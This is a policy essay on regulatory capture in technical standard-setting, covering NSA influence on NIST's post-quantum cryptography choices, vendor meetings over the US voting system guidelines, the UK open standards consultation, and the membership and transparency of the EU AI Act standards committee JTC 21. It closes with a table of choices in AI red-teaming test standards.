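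This falls well short of capture. Nobody has shown that NIST would have kept NewHope without the NSA's advice, or that Kyber was the worse choice for the public. Academics and company researchers, mostly in Europe, designed Kyber in public, and it has no unexplained constants like P and Q. In 2022 the NSA announced that it would require Kyber's largest version in national security systems. That is somewhat reassuring, though the Defense Department had used Dual_EC_DRBG too.

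Bernstein makes a separate complaint about Kyber-512, the smallest version. In *New Scientist*'s *Mathematician warns US spies may be weakening next-gen encryption*, he said that NIST had overestimated the work needed to break it by multiplying two numbers it should have added. He gave the full argument on the cr.yp.to blog in October 2023. The two numbers measure the work of computing and the work of fetching data from memory. If each step of an attack takes 1,000 units of computing and 1,000,000 units of fetching data, the step takes 1,001,000 units in total. Multiplying the two figures gives a billion, which makes the attack look about a thousand times harder than it is.

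Moody told the magazine that NIST disagreed with this analysis and that "intelligent people can have different views" on the question. Cryptographers do disagree about how to account for memory when estimating the difficulty of an attack too large for anyone to run. But whether NIST should have added or multiplied at a particular step is a narrower question, which it could settle by publishing the calculation line by line.

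The complaint that NIST made an arithmetical mistake is easy to confuse with the complaint that the NSA had too much influence on its choice, but either could be true without the other. One writer dismissed a "story going around" that the NSA had got NIST to choose Kyber over NTRU, another lattice design. In November 2023, Bernstein replied on the cr.yp.to blog (2023) that the *New Scientist* article never mentioned NTRU.

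### Process and staffing up to 2026

NIST has kept the competition format. In 2022 it asked for more signature methods to avoid depending too heavily on lattices, and it is still eliminating candidates. Smith (2026), in *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*, reported the latest selection in May.

NIST has been less careful with the rules themselves. IR 7977 commits NIST to reviewing the document every five years, which would mean by March 2021 and March 2026. NIST's publication history (2016) lists no edition after the first. NIST may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged, but the document's page doesn't record a review. The records dispute would be a good reason for one, since it has exposed at least one unclear point: whether the rules on acknowledging the NSA's contributions apply to the reports in which NIST explains its choices.

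Staffing is a more serious worry. The extra money in 2015 was meant to hire more cryptographers, but an agency can lose this capacity much faster than it builds it. Matthew Scholl, the head of NIST's Computer Security Division, left in 2025 along with other senior staff, while the federal government was encouraging employees to leave. With each departure, NIST also loses some memory of why it made its earlier decisions, though this matters less if staff have kept the records that IR 7977 calls for.

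NIST also depends on people from abroad. Belgian cryptographers designed the Advanced Encryption Standard, and IR 7977 counts guest researchers among NIST's main sources of outside expertise. The *Letter to NIST Acting Under Secretary Burkhardt Expressing Concern Over Problematic Policy*, sent by House Science Committee Democrats in February 2026, raises concerns about NIST's treatment of foreign guest researchers. Foreign cryptographers can attack a published design from anywhere, but if the policy keeps them from working at NIST, the agency will have fewer people in-house who can tell it when the NSA is wrong.

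## Vendor influence on government requirements: voting machines and document formats

A company that sells to the government usually has a plainer motive than an intelligence agency, because a strict requirement can raise its costs and a requirement for a rival's technology can lose it customers. In the United States, voting machine makers privately discussed the requirements for their machines with the officials revising those requirements. In Britain, a consultant advising Microsoft ran an official meeting about a policy that Microsoft opposed.

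### What the voting guidelines govern

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission in 2002 to write the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) and certify equipment against them. The guidelines cover machines that prepare ballots, record and count votes, and report results, but not voter registration systems or electronic poll books. States may ignore the guidelines, but a manufacturer that wants federal certification must comply. Eleven states required certification, according to Free Speech For People's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition* (2021), a court brief by an election-security group. Nine more states and the District of Columbia required testing to federal standards.

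The Election Assistance Commission began work on version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) in 2015. A committee chaired by NIST recommended the detailed requirements in February 2020, and the public could comment on them from March to June. Mona Harrington, the Commission's executive director, said at its *Meeting to Vote on Adoption of VVSG 2.0* (2021) that it had received 1,659 comments from 71 commenters. She said manufacturers wrote 46 per cent of the comments and non-profit groups 30 per cent.

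### How the wireless text changed

A radio in a voting machine gives an attacker a way to break in without touching the machine. Some counties nevertheless use wireless modems to send unofficial results to headquarters on election night.

The 2020 draft contained the rule "Voting systems must not be capable of establishing wireless connections". Gema Howell of NIST had told the drafting committee that "the voting system itself would not have any wireless capability built into it". Campaigners understood the rule as a ban on wireless hardware, and one group announced it under the title *EAC Votes to Ban Wireless and Internet Connectivity* (NEDC). But another clause required manufacturers to document how they had disabled wireless. It gave removing the hardware as one example, along with changing the machine's configuration and unplugging the antenna, which both leave the hardware in place.

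The final version kept the rule but added "as provided in this section" and put the three examples beside it. It also added a sentence to explain that the rule "does not prohibit wireless hardware" that cannot be used, for instance because the machine lacks the driver software. The draft had also forbidden machines "capable of" connecting to an outside network, whereas the final text forbids machines "configured to" do so.

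The Commission made other changes that could save manufacturers money or trouble. It replaced a ten-year lifespan requirement with other durability rules, relaxed a standard for locks, and deleted a ban on advertising and commercial logos on ballots. It also deleted a rule that would have opened some cryptographic voting methods to two years of public review before certification.

### The private meetings

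Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote in *Stark v. United States Election Assistance Commission* (2026), published by LAW.co, that between the two versions, in June and July 2020, the Commission's staff held five conference calls with a "VVSG 2.0 Implementation Working Group". Its members came from manufacturers, test laboratories and NIST. On the second call, Harrington invited them to discuss "why perhaps you cannot build to some of these requirements". She said staff would then do their own research and she would make a recommendation to the commissioners.

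The Commission did not announce the calls, so outsiders did not at first know there was a meeting to join. Free Speech For People heard about them anyway and asked to join on 4 August and again on 12 August, but got no reply. The lack of notice mattered more than the unanswered requests, because by then the group had met for the last time. Staff cancelled the next call on 6 August, citing "issues that have been raised", and soon afterwards cancelled the rest of a series planned to run until October.

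The Commission says the public first saw the revised text twelve days before the vote, while campaigners say it was nine. The Commission's Board of Advisors is supposed to get 90 days to review proposed guidelines. Voice of America reported that seven of the board's 35 members, including the chair, protested that the text had been "substantially altered". The commissioners adopted version 2.0 on 10 February 2021.

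### The Commission's defence

Nobody had certified a machine to VVSG 1.1, the previous update, and the Election Assistance Commission did not want to publish another standard that manufacturers would ignore. Manufacturers had testified that parts of the draft might be unworkable but had not made the technical problems clear, so staff met with them to ask about those problems. The agency's *Dispelling Misinformation about VVSG 2.0* said that manufacturers had no veto and that nobody could submit new comments through the meetings.

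This is a good reason to talk to manufacturers, but not to do it unannounced. Harrington also gave the commissioners a different explanation for the failure of version 1.1. Manufacturers and election officials had told her that companies skipped it because they expected version 2.0 within a year.

The Commission said it had never intended to ban wireless hardware and had only clarified the text, using wording that NIST supplied. Ordinary computer parts increasingly come with wireless chips, and custom parts without them could become expensive. Laboratories would also struggle to prove that a part contained no hidden wireless hardware. Every certified machine had been built to the 2005 guidelines, which explicitly allowed wireless communication, so version 2.0 was stricter than the rules it replaced. Smartmatic was the only manufacturer that had commented publicly on the wireless rule. It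 was worried about counties that transmit unofficial results, and the final text still does not let certified machines do that.

The argument about parts is the strongest of these, but a laboratory that cannot find a hidden chip would also struggle to confirm that the chip is disabled. More than 20 specialists called the change "recklessly naïve", according to Free Speech For People's *Statement Responding to EAC Memo on VVSG 2.0* (2021). The Commission answered that it also required other defences, including attempts by the laboratories to break into each system and paper or similar records that voters could check.

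The draft was ambiguous enough that both sides could have read it honestly. But because so many readers had taken it for a ban, the Commission should have asked for comments on the clarification.

### Two lawsuits

Free Speech For People first sued in March 2021 for records of the meetings. The Commission began releasing them the next month, and the two sides ended the case in May 2022.

In July 2021 the group sued again, this time with Philip Stark, a member of the Board of Advisors. Susan Greenhalgh, the group's adviser on election security, gave a sworn statement but was not a plaintiff. The plaintiffs argued that the Commission had changed the text without proper notice and that the working group was an advisory committee, which the Federal Advisory Committee Act would have required to meet in public. The Commission replied that it had sought individual opinions and had never asked the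 working group for a joint recommendation.

Kollar-Kotelly dismissed the case on 28 August 2026 without ruling on the merits. She held that the right to review the text belonged to the Board of Advisors as a whole, so Stark could not sue over it alone. She also held that Free Speech For People had no standing to challenge the guidelines because spending money on monitoring and advocacy is not a legal injury. She added that no version of the guidelines had banned wireless hardware, so the group would have had to monitor machines anyway. She found the claim about the meetings moot because the working group had disbanded and the Commission had said it would not revive it.

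An agency that consults a private group for six weeks and then dissolves it may never face a ruling on whether the meetings were lawful, because an outsider would have to discover the group and get a decision while it was still meeting.

Parties other than manufacturers may also want to change the guidelines. In June 2025, state officials objected to a further revision, which followed a presidential executive order. In comments published by States United (2025), they made much the same complaint, that the draft lacked the transparency and outside input the law required.

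### Britain's open standards consultation

In February 2012 the UK Cabinet Office asked for views on making open standards compulsory in government computing. In *Are open standards a closed barrier?*, a post on the government's digital blog, Humphries (2012) explained that the main aim was to cut costs by connecting systems and sharing software between departments.

The policy mattered a great deal for document formats, because a department whose files only one company's software handles well will probably keep buying that software, and so will people who exchange files with it. Microsoft Office used OpenXML, while free programs such as LibreOffice used the main alternative, the OpenDocument Format (ODF). Both were international standards, so the government could not choose between them just by asking for an "open" one. People also disagreed about patents. Microsoft and other companies wanted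 to allow standards whose patent holders charge reasonable royalties, but free software has no sale price from which to pay them. The campaigner Glyn Moody told Raw Story that defeat would put "a major cash cow" at risk for Microsoft.

On 4 April the Cabinet Office held a roundtable on competition and Europe. Andrew Hopkirk, an independent consultant, ran it without pay. Burton (2012), in *Open standards consultation extended after bias allegations*, reported complaints that vendors had packed the meeting and voted heavily to scrap the policy, and that campaigners for open standards had not been invited.

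It then emerged that Hopkirk was advising Microsoft on the consultation. In *Open Standards consultation*, Liam Maxwell (2012), the government's deputy chief information officer, wrote on 26 April that this "could be seen as a clear conflict of interest". Hopkirk had told officials that Microsoft was not paying him specifically to write its response, but had engaged him "to help them tease out the issues". Maxwell discounted the results of the session, promised to repeat it with a teleconference for people who could not attend, and extended the consultation by a month to 4 June.

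Hopkirk replied in a comment that he kept his activities strictly separate, that he supported open standards, and that nobody had asked him to promote a client's position in the consultation. Some attendees defended him. One, signing as Peter, said Hopkirk had kept order impartially and offered no opinions, and that Microsoft had its own representative in the room.

Microsoft was also lobbying openly. Archer recalled in *UK Government Consultation on Open Standards* that the early responses were heavily against the policy and that the company had made "strenuous efforts" to oppose it. The Cabinet Office still made open standards compulsory for central government in November 2012, with some exemptions, and required royalty-free patent licences.

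In July 2014 the UK government chose ODF for documents that people share and edit, and PDF or HTML for documents they only read. Microsoft had argued that the government should accept both ODF and OpenXML, because requiring one format would probably raise costs and annoy the public. The objection was serious, since converting files can damage their layout and many offices already used OpenXML. But if departments could use either format, everyone who dealt with them would still need software that handled both. Microsoft could still sell Office to the government because Office could read and write ODF.

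### When an interest becomes a conflict

Nearly everyone at the roundtable had an interest in the result, but a conflict of interest arises only when someone has accepted a duty to be impartial, or to act for one party, and has another job or loyalty that might influence how they carry out that duty. A person can have a conflict without behaving badly. Microsoft's representative did not have one, because nobody expected a Microsoft employee to be neutral, but Hopkirk did, because the Cabinet Office had engaged him as an independent facilitator, and a facilitator can affect who speaks and for how long.

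Peter argued that a conflict of interest arises only when someone's behaviour works against the common good, or appears to. That test is too strict, since participants can seldom tell whether a chair has subtly steered a discussion. He was more convincing when he doubted that anyone could know the subject well enough to moderate and have no interests at all. If he was right, the practical answer is to make people declare their interests and to prevent those with the most serious conflicts from chairing.

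A declaration also has to be specific. The Cabinet Office already knew that Hopkirk sat on a Microsoft customer council with about 40 other technology managers. It did not know about his work on the consultation, and a general list of affiliations might not have revealed it. Disclosure rules for AI standards could have the same problem.

### Were these cases of capture?

| | VVSG 2.0 | UK open standards |
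|---|---|---|
| Access to drafts | Everyone saw the first draft, but manufacturers also discussed it privately with staff | Anyone could respond to the proposals; campaigners said they were not invited to the first roundtable |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Manufacturers' interests were obvious, but the meetings were unannounced | The facilitator did not declare his work for Microsoft on the consultation |
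| Movement in the vendor's favour | Yes, compared with the usual reading of the draft; no, compared with the 2005 rules on wireless | No |
| Remedy | Release of records; a lawsuit dismissed after five years | A repeated session and an extra month, announced within 22 days |

The public interest, the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, is fairly clear for voting machines. Elections should be secure, and counties should be able to afford the equipment. The text moved towards the manufacturers' position after the private meetings, but nobody has shown that this harmed the public overall. Whether it did depends on how easily an attacker could reactivate disabled hardware and how much parts without that hardware would cost. The deletion of the ban on advertising is harder to justify, and the Commission does not mention it in its published defence, which concentrates on wireless.

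The evidence of intent is weaker, and the case for capture is much weaker than the case against the Commission's procedure. Manufacturers took part in the meetings and had an obvious motive to seek cheaper requirements, but the plaintiffs' brief cited only rumours that they pressed the Commission to allow wireless hardware. Harrington said the Commission relaxed the lock standard after hearing that it would burden local election offices, but did not say who had raised the problem. In Free Speech For People's *FSFP Senior Advisor on Election Security Susan Greenhalgh Discusses Our Recent Lawsuit* (2021), Greenhalgh complained more broadly that the Commission "relies too much on the vendors" for technical knowledge. That would make capture easier, as NIST's dependence on the NSA did, but does not prove it. The Commission could also act against manufacturers. Free Speech For People reports that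 it censured the largest, ES&S, for advertising machines with modems as federally certified when they were not.

The British case does not meet the second part of the test, a shift away from the public interest, because the government adopted the policy and the format that Microsoft had opposed. There is also no evidence that Microsoft arranged for Hopkirk to run the meeting. Peter complained that Open Forum Europe, a group that campaigns for open standards, was itself too close to the project. Repeating one session did not resolve that complaint.

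The Cabinet Office could correct its mistake easily because reporters and campaigners exposed it while the consultation was still open. The consultation also included six other roundtables, written responses and online questionnaires, according to the Cabinet Office's *An Analysis of the Public*. The policy might well have survived even if the roundtable's first result had stood.

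## Balance of interests: who writes Europe's AI standards

The Cabinet Office repeated its roundtable after outsiders found out whom the facilitator was advising. Outsiders would struggle to find out something similar about JTC 21, the committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that run it, do not publish its members' names or employers. Critics and officials have therefore had no agreed list of members to use when arguing about whether companies dominate the committee.

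### What balance means

Balance means that no single interest dominates a committee, but somebody has to choose the categories of interest and what to count, and EU law specifies neither. Suppose a helmet committee has five seats each for manufacturers, test laboratories and cyclists' groups. If the laboratories earn most of their income from the manufacturers, a cyclist could fairly say that one side holds ten of the fifteen seats. And if only the manufacturers have time to write drafts, that matters more than how many seats each group has.

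Balance matters more when a committee has to make moral or political choices as well as technical ones. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts. Their makers must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level. An engineer can measure whether a hiring program rejects more women than men, but has no special authority to decide how big a difference the law should tolerate. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, on how ambiguous wording like "acceptable" is. It also cites Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, who observed that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with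 fundamental rights.

A committee can avoid that question by standardising only the procedure, for example by listing the steps a company must take to look for bias. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told the group that standards bodies tend to do this and that it makes an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, pointed out that a company could complete every step and still sell a harmful system.

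### How JTC 21 works

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It revised the request in 2025, after the Act had become law. According to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the request explicitly required measures to include smaller firms and societal groups as well as large companies. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have done this.

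Experts write the drafts in five working groups, where they represent themselves or their employers, not a country. They decide by consensus, and the group's convenor judges when they have reached it. The national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, vote and make strategic decisions. Each body decides its position in a national "mirror committee" and sends a delegation to JTC 21's plenary meetings. A company can therefore argue for its position in the working group and again in every mirror committee it belongs to.

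Four non-voting organisations represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. Seven Commission officials observe the work, explain the law and point out problems, but do not draft or vote.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public enquiry. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the enquiry into the draft standard on quality management, the internal system a company uses to make sure it follows the Act. Countries had 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and comment, and 17 partner or liaison organisations could also comment. A second vote, called the Formal Vote, normally follows.

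### Why an open committee can be one-sided

In principle, anyone can take part. In its written *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission advises interested people and organisations to register with their national standards body. That body usually charges a membership fee, which a multinational can easily afford but a charity may not. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that a company with offices in several countries can also join several national bodies.

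The time required is a bigger burden than the fee. Experts generally pay for their own travel and hotels, and a company can treat an employee's committee work as part of the job. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), called gathering its members' views and attending the meetings "a full-time job". An expert from a non-profit group said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

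People outside the committee cannot follow its debates. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. The two organisations quoted this rule in a statement that the European Commission annexed to its reply to the EU's Ombudsman. Only participants receive the minutes. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to widen participation, refers readers to their national body for details because current projects are confidential. Once a standard is finished, CEN and CENELEC's members normally sell it.

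The code of conduct's rule against revealing other participants' identity or affiliation is narrower than critics suggest. The full sentence, as the Commission gives it, applies when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the rule without these limits. Many private seminars have a similar rule. But the non-profit expert understood the rules to forbid even discussing who was on the committee, and a cautious volunteer without a legal department will probably read them the same way.

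### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. In February that year about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. By October the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a standard could skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry result was positive, and that comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. According to ETUC, small groups of experts already active in the committee would finish the delayed drafts.

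CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry remained open to everyone. There was a good case for speed, because companies could not follow standards that did not exist. But the enquiry is the main chance for people outside the committee to object to the wording. If a disability group found a serious gap at that stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the gap still in it. Giving the late drafts to people who were already active also favoured those who could afford to attend regularly.

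The quality management standard, now called EN 18286, apparently did not take the shortcut. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and lists it as in force from 14 October. Neither step is enough to create a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews the substance of a standard after publication and only then decides whether to cite it.

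Most of JTC 21's work is unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents, some of them technical reports, and 35 in development. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which deal with some of the Act's central duties, are still drafts.

Lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly so that companies would have the standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amending regulation took effect, six days before the original deadline.

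Small companies have a large stake in the standards. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and Helsing, and looked particularly at how start-ups and smaller firms were dealing with the planned standards. They call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". A start-up without a team of lawyers needs a ready-made way to comply more than Microsoft does, but is much less able to send an engineer to meetings for three years.

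### Counting the members

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of the people involved in JTC 21, so it compiled its own list of 143 people. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles, added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages.

| Affiliation | People | Share of 143 |
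|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's main finding was that companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Companies alone fall well short of half, so the majority depends on counting consultants with them. There is a reasonable argument for doing so, since consultants work mostly for business and need not declare publicly whom they represent. Sources also told the group that large companies pay some consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. But the group did not know who the consultants' clients were, so it could not tell how many of the 24 consultants represented companies.

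The list is also incomplete. The Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, the combined share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants may be more likely to do so, because advertising a seat on JTC 21 could win them clients, while a civil servant gains little from it.

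"Industry" also covers a range of interests. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in businesses as different as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Roughly as many people came from all of civil society. The count supports the claim that business had many more seats than civil society, but the claim that "Big Tech" dominates needs other evidence.

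The Commission has given two different accounts of the membership. In January 2025, it acknowledged that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The task group that ran the questionnaire posted the results on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login, so the public cannot see how many people answered or what counted as "independent".

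Both sets of figures could be roughly right. If every consultant on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had ticked "independent", and everyone in the last row of the table was independent or worked for a public authority, companies would make up only 38 per cent and the others 62 per cent. The dispute may therefore be largely about how to classify consultants. CEN and CENELEC could settle that by asking the consultants who pays for their time.

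### From seats to influence

One diligent member may write more of a standard than thirty who rarely speak, so a head count doesn't show who changed the text. An officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and that "maximum five" actually wrote the standards. Civil society members told the Observatory that they were active in the working groups and were improving the protection of rights. Their number of seats may therefore understate their influence on drafts, although they have no vote at the end.

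The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, several anonymously. Some described companies speaking through several national delegations. One long-serving expert had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and voice similar opinions, and later realised that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment by someone from the same company who represented another country. The chair gives only each speaker's name and country, so other members may mistake agreement among seven colleagues for a European consensus.

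These accounts are more credible because they agree with one another. But the group chose its interviewees, most of those it quotes were critical of the process, and none identified a clause that changed as a result.

The membership of some national committees is public. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that 56 per cent of experts in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands represented corporate interests. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These figures are better evidence than the LinkedIn search because they come from published lists and because national committees decide how their countries vote.

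Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. The rules require heads of delegation to present the position their national committee has agreed. One expert thought the role still carried influence, because a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages others to object. In February 2024 the Irish body hosted a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission replied that the national bodies take turns as host and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath. The Dublin venue is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, but a committee that needed to show its independence could have met elsewhere.

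The editor of a draft may have more influence than the head of a delegation. Shrishak said that a standard often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, which gives an advantage to companies that already have an internal policy to send in. A company has less to change if the final standard is close to its own policy.

JTC 21 also borrows from international standards. A progress chart published in 2024 showed that more than a third of its projects were highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC standards. The chart listed an editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. Several of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, was less diverse than JTC 21. The four organisations that represent societal interests and small firms in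 Europe have no automatic right to attend SC 42. A consumer group in JTC 21 may therefore have to start from a text that a company employee wrote in meetings the group could not attend.

Using international texts has advantages. A company that sells in forty countries can follow one standard instead of several, and JTC 21 saves years of drafting. European experts also helped write many of those texts.

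### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

No public record links a change of wording in a JTC 21 standard to a particular participant. The closest thing to one is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage their work on AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it for SC 42 and was also the JTC 21 editor for the same subject. An expert who sat on both committees said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act.

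Other members objected that the Act regulates products, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes. ISO also took risk to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said the international definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. For instance, a bank could have treated unfair loan refusals mainly as a threat to its reputation.

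If the large companies did want the text adopted unchanged, they did not succeed. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because of its idea of risk and its overall purpose. The committee wrote its own standard, which became EN 18286.

This is some evidence that the safeguards worked, at least on a question where the law was clear enough to settle the argument. However, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and that some interviewees suspected large companies of causing delays on purpose to keep the work at ISO. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had a similar suspicion. Nobody has produced a document to support it, and there are innocent explanations, since the committee was trying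 to write standards on fundamental rights for the first time while the law was still changing.

On this evidence, a charge of capture against JTC 21 does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Critics can give a fair account of the public interest, because the Act names health, safety and fundamental rights, but without the drafts and comments they cannot show that a text moved away from that interest or that a company caused the change. Researchers could reconstruct the history of Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had to release its emails. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. Officials answered that they did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no access to documents showing the affiliations.

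### The case for heavy industry membership

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning the law into technical specifications takes people who know how AI products work, and that private companies are the main users of the finished standards. It also says that JTC 21 includes far more experts in law and fundamental rights than committees on other kinds of product safety do.

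It can also point to people in positions of responsibility. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That post is powerful because convenors judge consensus, but small firms are still businesses and may side with large ones against a costly requirement.

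The Commission's final argument is that it checks the finished standards. Its own staff will assess whether each one offers the protection the Act requires, has reproducible tests, and is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission has used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards for other laws, but it told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm, which has people on JTC 21, would not assess the AI standards. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it.

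This review can catch a standard that falls short of the law, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. It is less useful where the law allows several approaches. If two ways of measuring bias both satisfy the Act and one suits large companies, the Commission has no clear ground for rejecting that one. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

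### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter to the Commission, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions about the Commission's oversight, the secrecy of the process and the make-up of the committee.

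Anjinho first addressed the Commission's statement to the campaign group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. She found this hard to reconcile with the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to subject such work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission replied that it accepted this duty, and described its observers, the six-monthly reports and its review of the drafts. But it also said that it held no official statistics on whom the members represented, and that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission therefore could not look up the experts' employers when monitoring balance.

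The dispute over secrecy centred on another judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, since a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The first argument is a fair reading of the judgment, but it means that the public gains a right to see a standard only when it is too late to influence the text.

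The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under that rule, it said, companies that provide AI systems could not take part. That is a good reason not to copy the whole rule, but it doesn't justify keeping employers' names secret, since a member can disclose a conflict and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and in January 2025 it had cited data protection and copyright. National bodies in France, Britain and the Netherlands have made information about their AI committees' membership public.

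Anjinho was not satisfied at first. In April 2026 she wrote again to say that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally demand of CEN and CENELEC.

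In her decision of 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She reasoned that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

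The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission of failing in its duties, but it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because that question concerned two private organisations outside her remit. Her suggestions are not binding, but lawmakers may soon have a chance to go further. In October, Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, that the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the one that governs CEN and CENELEC's work for the EU.

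## Technical choices in AI evaluation and red-teaming standards that can favour one party

If CEN and CENELEC opened JTC 21's drafts to the public, readers would still have to recognise which clauses matter. In a standard for testing AI, some important clauses look like minor procedural details, such as the number of times a tester repeats a question. A participant who wants an easier test can ask for a small change to one of these clauses and give a credible technical reason.

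A rule might forbid a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison gas. Whoever writes the test for that rule must make at least seven decisions.

| Decision | Who gains from a strict rule | Who gains from a loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to include | People exposed to harms that a narrow test would miss | Developers whose models do badly on the harms left out |
| Which version of the model to test | Customers, who get the version that passed | Developers that update often, or that submit a more cautious version than they sell |
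| How much effort testers must make | The public, and rich developers if smaller rivals can't afford the testing | Developers whose models fail rarely, or only under skilled attack |
| What counts as a failure | People harmed by partial or indirect help | Developers whose models give incomplete but useful answers |
| Where to set the pass mark | Developers with the safest models | Developers with weaker models, and customers who want them sooner |
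| Who chooses the tester | Buyers, and laboratories with no ties to the developer | Developers, who can pick a lenient tester |
| What to publish | Buyers, researchers and competitors | Developers with poor results or genuine secrets |

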